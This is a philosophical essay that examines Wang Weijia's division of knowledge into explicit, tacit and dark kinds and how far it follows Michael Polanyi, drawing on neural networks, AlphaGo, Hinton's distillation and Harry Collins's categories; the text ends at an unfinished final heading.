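# Wang Weijia's explicit, tacit and dark knowledge, and what the scheme owes to Michael Polanyi

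## What does Wang Weijia mean by explicit, tacit and dark knowledge?

Wang Weijia, a Silicon Valley investor and the author of a Chinese bestseller on artificial intelligence, sorts knowledge into explicit, tacit and dark. Explicit knowledge (明知识) is knowledge that people can put into words, formulas or other symbols. Tacit knowledge (默知识) is knowledge that people can sense or put into practice but cannot express, such as how to ride a bicycle; the term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Dark knowledge (暗知识) is knowledge that people can neither sense nor express. Wang holds that machines, and only machines, now find this kind of knowledge.

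Wang, who also goes by Victor Wang, came to the subject from engineering. According to the 21st Century China Center's profile *Victor Wang*, he studied at the University of Science and Technology in China up to master's level, then took a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford, where he did research on neural networks. He then spent much of his career outside neural networks, working for American companies on semiconductors, fibre optics and mobile data networks. He co-founded GWcom in Silicon Valley in 1994 and holds twelve US patents in mobile internet and wearable computing. The profile also credits him with the world's first mobile stock-trading networks, though a short professional biography would be unlikely to mention rival claims. He founded and now runs AimTop Ventures, which invests in young technology companies. His book *Dark Knowledge* (暗知识) made the scheme known.

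### Two tests, three kinds

The classification comes from asking two yes-or-no questions about a piece of knowledge. Can people sense it? Can people express it?

Expression is the easier of the two tests to apply. Roughly, knowledge passes if someone can write it down as a sentence, an equation or a recipe. Sensing is vaguer, because it has to cover both perceiving something (the kettle is hot) and having a feel for how to do something (the bicycle is tipping, so steer this way). Otherwise a skill like cycling would not count as tacit knowledge.

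Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations, but Wang has only three kinds of knowledge. The extra combination is knowledge that people can express but cannot sense. Quantum mechanics is a candidate. Nobody perceives an electron in a superposition of two states, but a physicist can write down the equation that governs it and a student can learn it from a textbook. Since explicit knowledge requires only words, formulas or symbols, quantum mechanics counts as explicit. The table below follows from the definitions, but its examples are illustrations and are not drawn from Wang's book.

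| | People can express it | People cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| People can sense it | Explicit knowledge: a kettle of water boils if it stays on the fire | Tacit knowledge: how to keep a bicycle upright |
| People cannot sense it | Explicit knowledge: the equations of quantum mechanics | Dark knowledge: whatever the weights of a Go-playing network contain that no player can feel or state |

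So whether people can sense a piece of knowledge matters only when they can't express it, and there it separates the cyclist's skill from the machine's. The Chinese labels show the contrast better than the English ones do, because *ming* (明, "bright") and *an* (暗, "dark") are ordinary opposites, and *mo* (默, "silent") falls between them.

The bicycle also shows why someone might call something knowledge when nobody can state it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, points out that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride. The evidence that he knows how to ride is that he stays up. Successful performance is also the evidence for dark knowledge, but no person has even a felt sense of it like the cyclist's sense of the bicycle leaning.

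### How a neural network learns, and where it keeps what it learns

The idea of knowledge that only machines find depends on how neural networks work. A programmer who wanted to use explicit knowledge to recognise dogs in photographs would write rules about ears, fur and legs. A neural network is instead a long calculation in layers, and it contains no such rules. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight (an adjustable number), adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the layer above. Pixels go in at the bottom and a score for each possible label comes out at the top.

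Training means changing the weights. In *學習的奧祕是遺忘*, the Chinese version of a *Quanta Magazine* article, the science journalist Natalie Wolchover describes it as strengthening or weakening connections until the signals from a photograph of a dog reach the units associated with the concept "dog".

A toy network with a single weight, $w$, shows the arithmetic. It multiplies its input by $w$, which starts at 1. The training example is an input of 2 with a right answer of 6, so the first output, 2, is too low by 4. The squared error is $(2w-6)^2$, and its slope with respect to $w$ is $4(2w-6)$. The slope is −16 at the start, so raising $w$ will reduce the error. The training procedure moves $w$ a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, $w$ goes up by 0.8 to 1.8 and the output becomes 3.6. The next two steps bring the output to 4.56 and then to about 5.14, and with more steps $w$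 settles at 3.

This toy program learned to multiply by three without anyone writing that rule into it. Its knowledge is still explicit, because anyone who opens the program and finds a 3 can say what it has learned.

Real networks use the same kind of procedure, but with so many more weights that it is no longer easy to read off what they have learned. The philosopher Huiren Bai (2022), in *The Epistemology of Machine Learning*, puts the number in the hundreds of millions. Bai adds that the steps between layers are non-linear, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of many others. A person can look at every weight in the network and still not learn what makes a picture a picture of a dog.

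*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, a 2015 paper on protecting classifiers from doctored inputs, notes that a network's knowledge is present in its output probabilities as well as its weights. The probabilities are far easier to read, and an older meaning of "dark knowledge" comes from them. For dark knowledge in Wang's sense, the weights are the natural place to look.

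### AlphaGo and move 37

The best-known possible example of such knowledge comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian, 2016), many people had expected computers to take another ten to thirty years to reach the level of top professionals.

Go suits the argument because human players already have both explicit and tacit knowledge of the game. The rules and the proverbs that beginners learn are explicit, while a professional's sense that a group of stones looks weak is largely tacit. The question is whether AlphaGo had knowledge that was neither explicit nor tacit.

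Its training gives a reason to think it might. In Founding Fuel's *As machines become more intelligent they also become unpredictable*, Kartik Hosanagar explains that AlphaGo first trained on more than 30 million moves by expert players, then played millions of games against itself. A program that copies experts can learn at most what they already know, including what they know tacitly. In self-play, the weights change according to who won. If an odd-looking kind of move tends to lead to wins, the weights shift towards it, even if no human has thought of it, felt it or approved of it.

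Move 37 of the second game looked like a product of that process. AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the right-hand side of the board where professionals did not expect one. Wei collects the reactions in *Chasm of comprehension*. One commentator, who held the highest professional rank, called it "a very strange move", and the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five games to none the previous October, was at first incredulous. Lee left the room, took nearly fifteen minutes to reply, and lost the game.

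The candidate for dark knowledge here is whatever in AlphaGo's weights made that move come out ahead of the others. The move itself is a point on a grid that Lee could see and anyone can name. Some of the case for it was also ordinary knowledge, because AlphaGo searched ahead through possible continuations, and a line of play can be written down. The puzzlement of a few experts during the match is good evidence that the program had found something the best players did not have in March 2016, but a test that short is much weaker evidence that they could never acquire it.

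A later version of the program, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the basic rules, as Bai notes, so anything else it knew about good play did not come from people. This removed the possible objection that AlphaGo had merely rearranged its human examples. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman play with no human input, since human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable".

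Bai uses this case to build a category very close to Wang's, without citing Wang. Bai's "machine knowledge" consists of relationships among data where people cannot perceive the data and mathematical tools cannot express the relationships. These conditions roughly match the two tests of sensing and expressing. Bai's main example is the full set of parameters in AlphaGo Zero.

Bai gets there with a different grid, which asks whether people can observe a phenomenon and whether they can infer it from a law. People can infer the Earth's position in a thousand years but cannot observe it. They have plenty of weather records, but strict deduction from laws gives poor forecasts. For Bai, neural networks deal with the remaining case, where people can neither observe a phenomenon nor infer it from a law. On this account, the case exists because human senses work in three dimensions of space and one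 of time, so people perceive and understand only a small part of the correlations in data. That would make machine knowledge very plentiful, though Bai gives no figure and it is hard to see how anyone would count it.

Bai's main reason for calling a network's output knowledge is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can explain why the process is reliable. On that view, a person may accept the output of a well-tested network as knowledge without understanding the network. Bai does not treat the network itself as a knower, describing it as lacking self-awareness and producing knowledge unconsciously.

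### Hinton's dark knowledge

"Dark knowledge" already had a different meaning in machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used the phrase for the information in the small probabilities that a trained network assigns to wrong answers. The term relates to distillation, a technique in which a small network is trained to imitate a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) set out the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

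A classifier ends with one score per class, $z_i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $q_i$, that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. In an invented example, a network processes a photograph of a dog and gives "dog" a score of 5, "wolf" 2 and "teapot" −1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.39 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. At a temperature of 4, dividing the scores by 4 gives 1.25, 0.5 and −0.25. Their exponentials are about 3.49, 1.65 and 0.78, so the probabilities are much closer together.

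| Class | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Wolf | 2 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Teapot | −1 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

An ordinary training label for this photograph is 1 for dog and 0 for wolf and teapot. The network's probabilities also show that the animal looks more like a wolf than like a teapot. *Knowledge Distillation via Weighted Ensemble of Teaching Assistants* (2022) describes the transfer of this dark knowledge as the main objective of distillation, and describes it as lost at low temperatures. "Lost" is slightly too strong, since the wolf is still about twenty times as probable as the teapot at a temperature of 1. But both probabilities are so close to zero that they have little influence on a second network's training. Raising the temperature makes them large enough to matter, but raising it too far spoils the effect because all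 three probabilities approach one third.

In the simplest form of the procedure, the large network produces these softened probabilities for a set of examples, and the small network is trained to match them at the same high temperature. After training, the small network runs at a temperature of 1. Hinton and colleagues also describe a version that adds the ordinary labels as a second target, since a small network usually cannot match the large one exactly and it helps if its errors lean towards the right answer. The training signal from the softened probabilities shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, so at a temperature of 4 it is about a sixteenth of its size at a temperature of 1, and multiplying it by 16 restores the balance between the two targets.

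Hinton's dark knowledge would count as explicit, not dark, in Wang's scheme because it can be expressed. Anyone can print the numbers 0.28 and 0.13 and say in plain words what they mean. People overlook it only because they usually take a classifier's top answer and ignore the rest.

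## What did Polanyi mean by tacit knowledge, and how much of it does Wang keep?

Michael Polanyi was born in Budapest in 1891, qualified in medicine and became a leading physical chemist before he turned to philosophy. He left Germany for Manchester to escape the Nazis. Héder suggests in *Knowing your robot* that a trip to the Soviet Union in 1935 helped shape Polanyi's philosophy. There the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin told him that pure science was a bourgeois pastime. Polanyi came to believe that scientists, like cyclists, depend on skill and judgement they cannot fully put into words.

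He argued this at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), which the University of Chicago Press describes as an attack on the idea of the "wholly dispassionate researcher". *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) opens with his best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell", as quoted by Stripe Press. He added that this seems obvious but that its exact meaning is hard to state. He had already tried to state it in his 1962 paper *Tacit Knowing*.

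### Attending from one thing to another

Someone walking blindfolded with a stick at first feels it jerk against their hand. With practice, they stop attending to the jerks and feel the tip of the stick knocking against a kerb. The jerks continue, and the person still needs them to find the kerb. Polanyi calls the awareness of the jerks subsidiary and the awareness of the kerb focal. Tacit knowing is the act that joins them, in which a person attends *from* some things *to* something else.

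For Polanyi, a person cannot focus on a thing and use it as a clue to something else at the same time. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. If someone says "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, the word stops meaning anything to them. Polanyi thought the meaning of a clue was its bearing on the thing it helps a person notice, so focusing on the clue alone destroys its meaning.

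Polanyi calls the way a practised person relies on the stick "indwelling". People know their own bodies almost entirely by relying on them to deal with other things. A person who has mastered a stick, an oar or a language relies on it as if it were part of the body.

Recognition has this structure too. Polanyi describes how the British police built a suspect's likeness from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, with the witness picking the closest match for each. The resulting picture was still only one clue among others. The same witness might pick the suspect out of a line-up at once, because people recognise a face by relying on features they can't list.

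### The cyclist and the equation

Polanyi's cyclist can ride without knowing how he keeps his balance. But a physicist can work out a good part of the answer. In a steady turn, the road pushes up on the bicycle with a force equal to the weight, $mg$, and friction pushes it sideways with the force $mv^2/r$ needed to follow a curve of radius $r$ at speed $v$. The bicycle holds its lean when these two forces together point along the line of the lean. For a lean of $\theta$ from the vertical, that means

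$$\tan\theta = \frac{mv^2/r}{mg}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

At a lean of 5 degrees and a speed of 5 metres per second, the radius is about 29 metres. At 2.5 metres per second it is about 7 metres. A cyclist who starts to tip to the right can recover by steering right on a tighter curve than the equation gives for that lean and speed, so that the sideways push brings the bicycle upright. Slow riding is wobbly because, by the same equation, the front wheel has to turn further to hold the lean. If the axles are a metre apart, it has to turn by roughly 2 degrees at the higher speed and roughly 8 degrees at the lower one.

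The rule can therefore be written in one line of symbols, but nobody learns to ride from it. A beginner doesn't know the value of $\theta$ and has no time to calculate $r$, and the formula leaves out gusts, gravel and the rider's shifting weight. A longer formula could include these, but the beginner would still have to turn it into movements of the arms and hips, and any instructions for doing that would also have to be carried out. Polanyi makes this point about teaching in general. He says instructions work only if the pupil makes an "intelligent and dexterous effort" to follow them, and in doing so the pupil discovers something the teacher was unable to say.

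A modified bicycle makes the gap easy to see. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes a video in which Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist, tries a bicycle that his welder friends built with a gear that reverses the steering. The change takes one sentence to explain, and Sandlin understood it, but he still couldn't ride the bicycle. His explicit knowledge was complete in the relevant respect and his old skill was intact, but neither helped him.

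The claim that people "cannot express" how to ride a bicycle can be understood in a weak or a strong sense, a distinction that Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing: What it is and Why it Matters*, takes from the education researcher Georg Hans Neuweg. In the weak sense, the person with the skill cannot put it into words but an observer can, as the physicist does for the cyclist. In the strong sense, nobody can under any circumstances. Malik reads Polanyi as holding the strong view.

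The 1962 paper supports that reading, though Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and that this can help in training. He denies that such studies are ever complete, or that mastering the separate acts amounts to mastering the skill. The part that stays unsaid is the ability to use the facts, rather than an extra fact about bicycles that physicists have missed.

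Malik finds it implausible that only the physicist has knowledge and that an ability like the cyclist's doesn't count, since the physicist's knowledge comes from studying what the cyclist already does. That seems right, but Wang's test of expression could still refer to expression by the cyclist or by anyone. The cyclist can't express the skill, while the skill can be expressed in part if anyone may do it, and a yes-or-no test doesn't allow for a partial answer.

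### One stock of knowledge or two?

The equation also illustrates Polanyi's more radical claim that all explicit knowledge has a tacit component. To use the equation, a person has to see that $\theta$ stands for the tilt of a particular bicycle. A definition can help, but it consists of more words, and at some point the reader has to understand without further explanation. Polanyi argues that no statement carries conviction unless someone understands it, and that "all understanding is tacit". He applies this even to an imagined mathematical theory of the entire universe, because a person would still have to relate the theory to experience.

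On this view, explicit knowledge always depends on tacit knowing, though a person can have tacit knowledge that nobody has put into words. The two are therefore not separate stocks that a person might hold in different amounts. Cannon argues in *Construing Polanyi's Tacit Knowing as Knowing by Acquaintance* that the theory is more radical than people often suppose, because it makes direct contact with reality the foundation of all human knowing.

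Polanyi's claim is radical partly because of how he defines "tacit knowing". He openly extends the term from the clues themselves to the whole process of integrating them, and then identifies it with understanding. Under that definition, it is not surprising that all knowledge has a tacit part. This claim is harder to test than the observation about cyclists, which is a discovery about people and could have turned out false. But it does describe something real, because a reader cannot understand a page of equations without connecting the symbols to something.

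Many readers met the word "tacit" in a different theory, about how companies create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms. The Japanese management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka developed this theory from 1990, later with Hirotaka Takeuchi. An apprentice picks up a skill by working beside a master, and the knowledge stays tacit. The master then puts some of it into words, someone combines the notes with other documents to make a manual, and new staff practise its contents until they become habit. In this theory, tacit knowledge is a stock in people's heads that a firm can draw out, write down and put back.

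Polanyi gives this theory some support, because he says that switching attention to the particulars reduces the tacit character of knowing. But he rejects the idea that anyone could make tacit knowledge fully explicit. He argues that fully formalising an art would turn it into a set of mathematical operations and destroy it as an art. The maxims that a critic or coach extracts are useful only to someone with the skill to apply them.

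The history of Venetian glass shows why the difference matters. According to Stripe Press, Venice ordered its glassmakers to the islands of Murano in 1291, and their workshops thrived for five centuries until Napoleon conquered the city in 1797 and broke up the guilds. Within a generation the industry had collapsed, and the knowledge was hard to revive. Someone following Nonaka might say that the glassmakers should have written more down. Polanyi's theory implies that a better manual would have helped but could not have replaced the chain of masters and apprentices.

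The argument continues in Chinese scholarship. In *What is tacit knowledge in physical education?*, Wang Ming and Liu (2026) argue that tacit and explicit knowledge in sport are not two types on the same level. They reject a "logic of conversion" between the two because they see an athlete's tacit knowledge as a bodily understanding of a situation that the athlete can neither put into words nor convert.

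Like Nonaka, Wang Weijia sorts knowledge into separate kinds and treats explicit knowledge as standing on its own, with no tacit knowing underneath. But on whether tacit knowledge can be made explicit, Wang is closer to Polanyi, and even stricter. In Nonaka's account, firms turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge all the time, whereas Wang defines tacit knowledge as what people cannot express. The similarities with Nonaka aren't evidence that Wang borrowed from him, since anyone who sorts knowledge with yes-or-no questions will end up with separate kinds.

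### Knowledge that no person has

Polanyi held that all knowing is "rooted in an act of personal judgment". A scientist who claims a discovery commits himself to the belief that it is real, though he may be wrong. Dark knowledge seems to be the opposite, because no person has judged it, felt it or committed to it.

In his 1962 paper, Polanyi criticizes a thought experiment in physics, and his argument also applies well to a neural network's weights. Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined a mind that knew the position and motion of every particle in the universe and could therefore calculate the whole future. Polanyi replies that nobody could tell from a complete atomic chart of a frog that it was a frog. The chart would contain every particular, but no one could attend from the particulars to the animal. A printout of AlphaGo's weights is much like that chart. By Polanyi's standard, it would not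 amount to knowledge of Go for anyone reading it, even if every number were correct.

The comparison is limited because a chart does nothing by itself, while AlphaGo's weights process a board position and help to produce a move. Perhaps the program itself does the integrating that people reading its weights cannot do. Two recent papers by followers of Polanyi disagree about whether it does.

Héder argues that robots are tacit knowers "at least on the level of animals". Polanyi credited all animals with tacit powers, even the amoeba, because each has an active centre that coordinates what it does. An autonomous robot also has a point where information and control come together, it does things that a description of its physics would not capture, and it has little or no ability to explain itself. Héder thinks it would be arbitrary to deny it tacit knowledge because it isn't biological. He responds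 to the objection that computers merely follow explicit instructions by arguing that the code is the programmer's explicit knowledge, and that crediting the machine with it confuses a description of the machine with the machine.

Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, accepts much of the likeness between neural networks and tacit knowing. A network combines many inputs into an output with a meaning that none of them has alone, much as a person combines clues. The layers in between, like a skill, are hard to explain in ordinary concepts. But Lowney holds that current systems only mimic tacit knowing, because they do not dwell in their clues. People supply the meaning of the inputs and outputs. Lowney leaves open that some future machine might do better.

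Polanyi's writing can support either side. He says that subsidiary awareness may be inaccessible to consciousness, so a machine's lack of feeling for its inputs would not disqualify it. But he also says that focal awareness is always conscious. If that is a strict requirement, a machine without consciousness has no focal awareness, and Lowney is right. It is then hard to see how an amoeba could qualify unless it is conscious.

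Neither answer gives Wang a third kind of knowledge. On Lowney's view the network has no knowledge of its own, while on Héder's AlphaGo has tacit knowledge, which is new only because AlphaGo is not an animal. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017) similarly called whatever the program had learned "entirely implicit", because the program could not communicate its knowledge and people could access it only by playing against the program.

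The best reply on Wang's behalf is that he is classifying knowledge rather than knowers. His two tests are whether people can sense it and whether they can express it, so the same knowledge could be tacit for a machine and dark for us. The distinction affects how people can learn it. A Murano master who could not explain his craft could still pass it on, because an apprentice with a similar body and senses could learn it by working beside him. A Go professional can learn a good deal from studying AlphaGo's games, but cannot pick up the way its weights evaluate a position as the apprentice picks up the craft. If people cannot learn some of what the program has learned, however long they study it, a separate name for that part is useful.

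The reply depends on a reliabilist standard like Bai's, under which dependable results are enough for knowledge. That standard conflicts with Polanyi's whole project, which was to argue that knowledge can't be separated from the person who knows.

### What Wang takes, changes and adds

Wang keeps the word "tacit" and the observation behind it, that people can do things they cannot explain. Like Polanyi, he counts good performance as evidence of knowledge.

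Wang's largest change is to make tacit knowledge one of three kinds of knowledge. For Polanyi, tacit knowing is something a person does whenever they understand anything, including an equation. In Wang's scheme, a physicist reading an equation is dealing with explicit knowledge instead.

Wang also classifies knowledge by whether people can sense it, which Polanyi never did. In the 1962 paper, Polanyi cites an experiment by Ralph Hefferline and colleagues in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. He counts this as an especially strong form of tacit knowing. It is harder to classify in Wang's scheme. The subjects could put the knowledge into practice, which suggests tacit knowledge, but they could neither sense nor express what they were doing, which is how Wang describes dark knowledge.

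| | Polanyi | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| What "tacit" describes | An act of relying on some things to attend to another | A kind of knowledge |
| Explicit knowledge | Always depends on tacit knowing | A separate kind |
| Putting a skill into words | Possible in part, never completely | Not possible, by definition |
| Clues that people use but cannot feel | Part of tacit knowing | Unclear |
| Knowledge that no person has | No place for it, unless a machine can be a knower | Dark knowledge |

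Wang adds dark knowledge itself and the claim that only machines find it. Polanyi's theory already included knowledge that was neither felt nor spoken, but it always belonged to a living creature that was using it for something. Other people could sometimes detect it, too. Hefferline's team detected the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times, so they could describe exactly what their subjects were doing while the subjects had no idea.

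## Does the classification hold together?

Whether the twitch in Hefferline's experiment passes Wang's test of expression depends on who does the expressing and what "express" means. The word "sense" is no clearer.

### What counts as expressing something?

Expressing a piece of knowledge could mean writing it down in symbols of any kind, putting it in a form that people can follow, or putting it so well that someone who studies it gains the ability. Writing down the rules of Go does all three, so nobody has to choose between these meanings. But a trained network's knowledge can be expressed in one sense and not in another.

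A trained network's weights can count as either explicit or dark in Wang's scheme, depending on what it means to express knowledge. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 had 60 million weights, according to the philosophy preprint *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024). An engineer can save those weights in a file and print them as symbols, and Wang counts whatever people can put into symbols as explicit. A second computer that loads the file will recognise dogs as well as the first. But a person reading the weights aloud at one a second, day and night, would need almost two years and would learn nothing about dogs. If expressing knowledge means putting it in a form people can follow, the file's contents are dark. Thalmann (2026), in the University of Vienna master's thesis *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, calls such a file explicit "only in a machine-readable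 sense".

The trouble with the weights in a trained network is that they usually have no recognisable names, not that they are numbers. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, also judged positions with more than 8,000 numerical parameters, as Shevchenko (2025) notes in *Tacit Knowledge*. But these included things a chess player would recognise, such as king safety or a rook on an open file, because grandmasters had advised on them.

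| | Someone can write it in symbols | People can follow what is written | Studying it gives a person the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules of Go | Yes | Yes | Yes, to play legally |
| Keeping a bicycle upright | In part | In part | No |
| What an image network has learned | Yes, as weights | No | No |

Wang needs a test that the rules of Go pass and that the cyclist's skill and the network's knowledge both fail. Requiring only that knowledge can be written in symbols is too weak, because the network's knowledge can be. Requiring a form that people can follow is still too weak, because the physicist's account of balance partly meets that standard for cycling. Wang gets the results he wants only if the account must teach the skill.

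The demand that a text be enough to teach explicit knowledge is hard to meet. Few people could learn quantum mechanics from a textbook without exercises and a teacher, and Polanyi would say that no text teaches anything by itself. Wang could reasonably require only that the text be enough for an ordinary student with the usual preparation. The line between explicit and tacit would then be vague, which is acceptable, but it would also move with the student's schooling. The same page of equations could be explicit knowledge for a physicist and useless to a reader without that training.

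### What counts as sensing something?

A person may sense something by perceiving it, by feeling it from within, as a cyclist feels the bicycle lean, or by grasping it intuitively, as a Go professional grasps that a group of stones is weak. The choice among these meanings matters, as a case involving chest X-rays shows. Thalmann describes research from 2018 on networks that detect pneumonia. They appeared to do very well, partly because they had picked up marks that varied with the hospital and the equipment, such as markers in the corner of the image. Any radiologist can see a corner marker, but none had a feel for it as a clue to pneumonia, and at first neither the doctors nor the developers knew that the networks relied on it.

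So people could sense what the networks were using if "sense" means perceive, but not if it means grasp intuitively. The natural answer for Wang is that people must sense the knowledge itself, here the link between marker and diagnosis, and not just the things it is about. He needs the same answer for Go, because Lee could see every stone on the board. Bai would find it harder to give this answer, because Bai's "machine knowledge" requires data that people cannot perceive.

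The markers are awkward for Wang in another way. Nobody had grasped or stated the trick, but it became explicit once somebody noticed the markers and could explain it in a sentence.

### Dark knowledge or plain ignorance?

Wang classes quantum mechanics as explicit knowledge, although nobody can sense what it describes. The physician Stephen Henry, writing in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), imagines a case that shows how such knowledge might become explicit. A patient's rash comes and goes with small changes in her temperature and in the antibodies in her blood. She cannot feel her antibodies, so she cannot tell the doctor what sets the rash off. Doctors might build a machine that measures both quantities continuously and use its readings to derive an equation that predicts the rash. Anyone could then state the rule, although the patient still could not feel her antibodies.

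Wang's two conditions for dark knowledge, that nobody can sense it and nobody can express it, do not separate what a machine has found from what is still undiscovered. The rule met both conditions before the machine found it, and so did the equations of quantum mechanics in 1850. But nobody would say that dark knowledge of quantum mechanics existed then; people were just ignorant of it.

Wang can fix this by requiring that dark knowledge already be in use somewhere. AlphaGo won games with what it had learned, whereas nothing in 1850 used quantum mechanics to make predictions. The requirement suits Wang's scheme, which treats good performance as evidence of knowledge. But it adds a third test, which assumes that a machine's success amounts to knowing something.

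Wang counts everything people can express as explicit, whether or not they can sense it. This does less harm, because people can pass on an equation either way. But it means that any dark knowledge researchers manage to state in a usable form becomes explicit at once, even if nobody ever comes to sense it.

### Kinds of knowledge, or stages?

The rash and the X-ray markers both change category, which suggests that Wang may be sorting states of human knowledge rather than kinds of knowledge. Knowledge can also move in the other direction. Thalmann recounts how the US National Nuclear Security Administration tried to restart production of a warhead material, codenamed Fogbank, after a quarter of a century. The agency had documents describing the process, but almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left, and it found that it no longer knew how to make the material.

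The sociologist Harry Collins, who sorts out the varieties of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sees no puzzle in knowledge changing category. In his reply to critics in the Polanyi Society journal, he says that knowledge is tacit while it is tacit, which affects how people can pass it on, and explicit when it is explicit. Wang could likewise argue that dark knowledge is worth distinguishing even if it can later become another kind.

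Wang could not then say that dark knowledge is permanently beyond people, because that claim needs a much stronger "cannot". Collins distinguishes eight grades of "cannot", from inconvenient to impossible, but Wang's definitions use only one.

### Dark knowledge among Collins's categories

Collins classifies tacit knowledge by the reason nobody has put it into words. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe but haven't. A craftsman, for example, may leave something unsaid to guard a secret, or because he doesn't realise the apprentice needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what human bodies and brains can do without instructions, or could not do by following them. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Cycling through Amsterdam takes balance and a sense of what drivers expect, and that sense would be a poor guide in Delhi.

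Thalmann points out that the X-ray markers are relational, because they only needed to be noticed. The weights are closer to the somatic kind. Collins argues that the only reason people cannot ride a bicycle by following rules is that they are too slow. On a small asteroid with almost no gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could look up each correction in a booklet. Thalmann sees a similar limit with networks, where the whole calculation is available but too long and fine-grained for people to use.

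Wang has a strong answer to this comparison. A person with unlimited patience could work through the 2012 image network by hand, but at one multiplication a second, a single photograph would take at least two years or so. They would end up with the label "dog" and no idea why. The cyclist on the asteroid knows what each instruction is for, because the bicycle is falling to the left and the booklet explains how to stop it. Slowing everything down solves the cyclist's problem, but it would not help the person with the photograph understand the label. Some dark knowledge is therefore hard for people in a way that the somatic category does not cover.

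The collective category fits worst. Collins doubts that machines can acquire this kind of knowledge, since a living language keeps changing and a machine with a fixed store of it soon goes out of date. A network that keeps learning from new text might solve this, but Thalmann objects that it learns from a filtered record of what people do, and that nobody can hold it to account as they would a fellow member of the community. These objections don't apply to Go, whose rules stay the same. Much of what a language model learns about ordinary usage isn't dark knowledge anyway, because ordinary speakers have it too.

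Collins also distinguishes four senses of "explicable", which Lowney sets out and applies to networks. Elaboration means supplying more detail, which doesn't help someone who already has 60 million weights. Transformation means changing something into a form people can read, as a translator does, and scientific explanation means giving an account of how it works. Dark knowledge is whatever still lacks both transformation and explanation. The fourth sense is mechanisation. Collins holds that engineers who build a machine that can ride a bicycle have made the skill explicit, because they can analyse the machine into parts and state what the parts do. By that standard AlphaGo made its knowledge of Go explicit just by playing well, and "dark knowledge" is a contradiction in terms.

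That conclusion is premature. Engineers who build a riding robot by hand choose each part for a purpose, while AlphaGo's engineers designed a training process that set the weights through games. In the Polanyi Society exchange, Collins explains that building a machine counts as making something explicit because nobody would build one unless they could "use/interpret it". People can use AlphaGo, but it is less clear that they can interpret it, and Wang's category of dark knowledge depends on separating use from interpretation.

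### Does a network know anything?

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. The test for know-how is performance, as with the cyclist. Networks recognise images and transcribe speech about as well as people, and they play Go better, so the preprint concludes that they produce know-how.

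On this account, networks mostly fail to produce "knowledge with a rationale", which comes with a theory that supports it and shows where it breaks down. In an example from Leibniz, the Greeks and Romans had ample evidence that day turns to night and back within twenty-four hours, yet the rule fails in Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. Newton's mechanics explains the rule and corrects it for the far north, and the evidence for the mechanics from tides and pendulums also supports the rule. People could hardly fit a network's findings into such a theory without understanding them.

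The preprint acknowledges that research on explaining networks may yet succeed and that people know what data a network was given. The philosopher Emily Sullivan gives the example of Deep Patient, a network that predicted illnesses from medical records but had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, which made the frequency of tests a poor predictor.

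This argument works best for networks that give a label or a move. A language model can also write out a proof, which a reader can check like any other. The proof is explicit and has a rationale, even if nobody can say how the weights produced it. On this argument, networks like AlphaGo seem to have something quite familiar, since a cyclist also has know-how without a rationale. Wang would reply that AlphaGo's know-how is different because no human shares it, while millions of people know how to ride a bicycle.

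Thalmann is warier of inferring knowledge from performance. One of the thesis's examples is a network that Wu and Zhang trained to tell "criminal" faces from "non-criminal" ones. Given one face of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 95 per cent of the time. Thalmann denies that its outputs were knowledge, because the score had no support from outside the data. Thalmann counts a network's outputs as knowledge only if the system is technically sound, experts connect its task to established science, and other people test the results. Even then, the knowledge belongs mainly to the people and institutions around the network.

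That is a serious objection to dark knowledge, because the main evidence for it is good performance. The objection is weakest in Go, where winning is the goal itself rather than a proxy for something else. Wang's case is therefore strongest for games. A claim that a network has dark knowledge of people's characters or illnesses needs much more evidence than a high score.

### Does the scheme need a third category?

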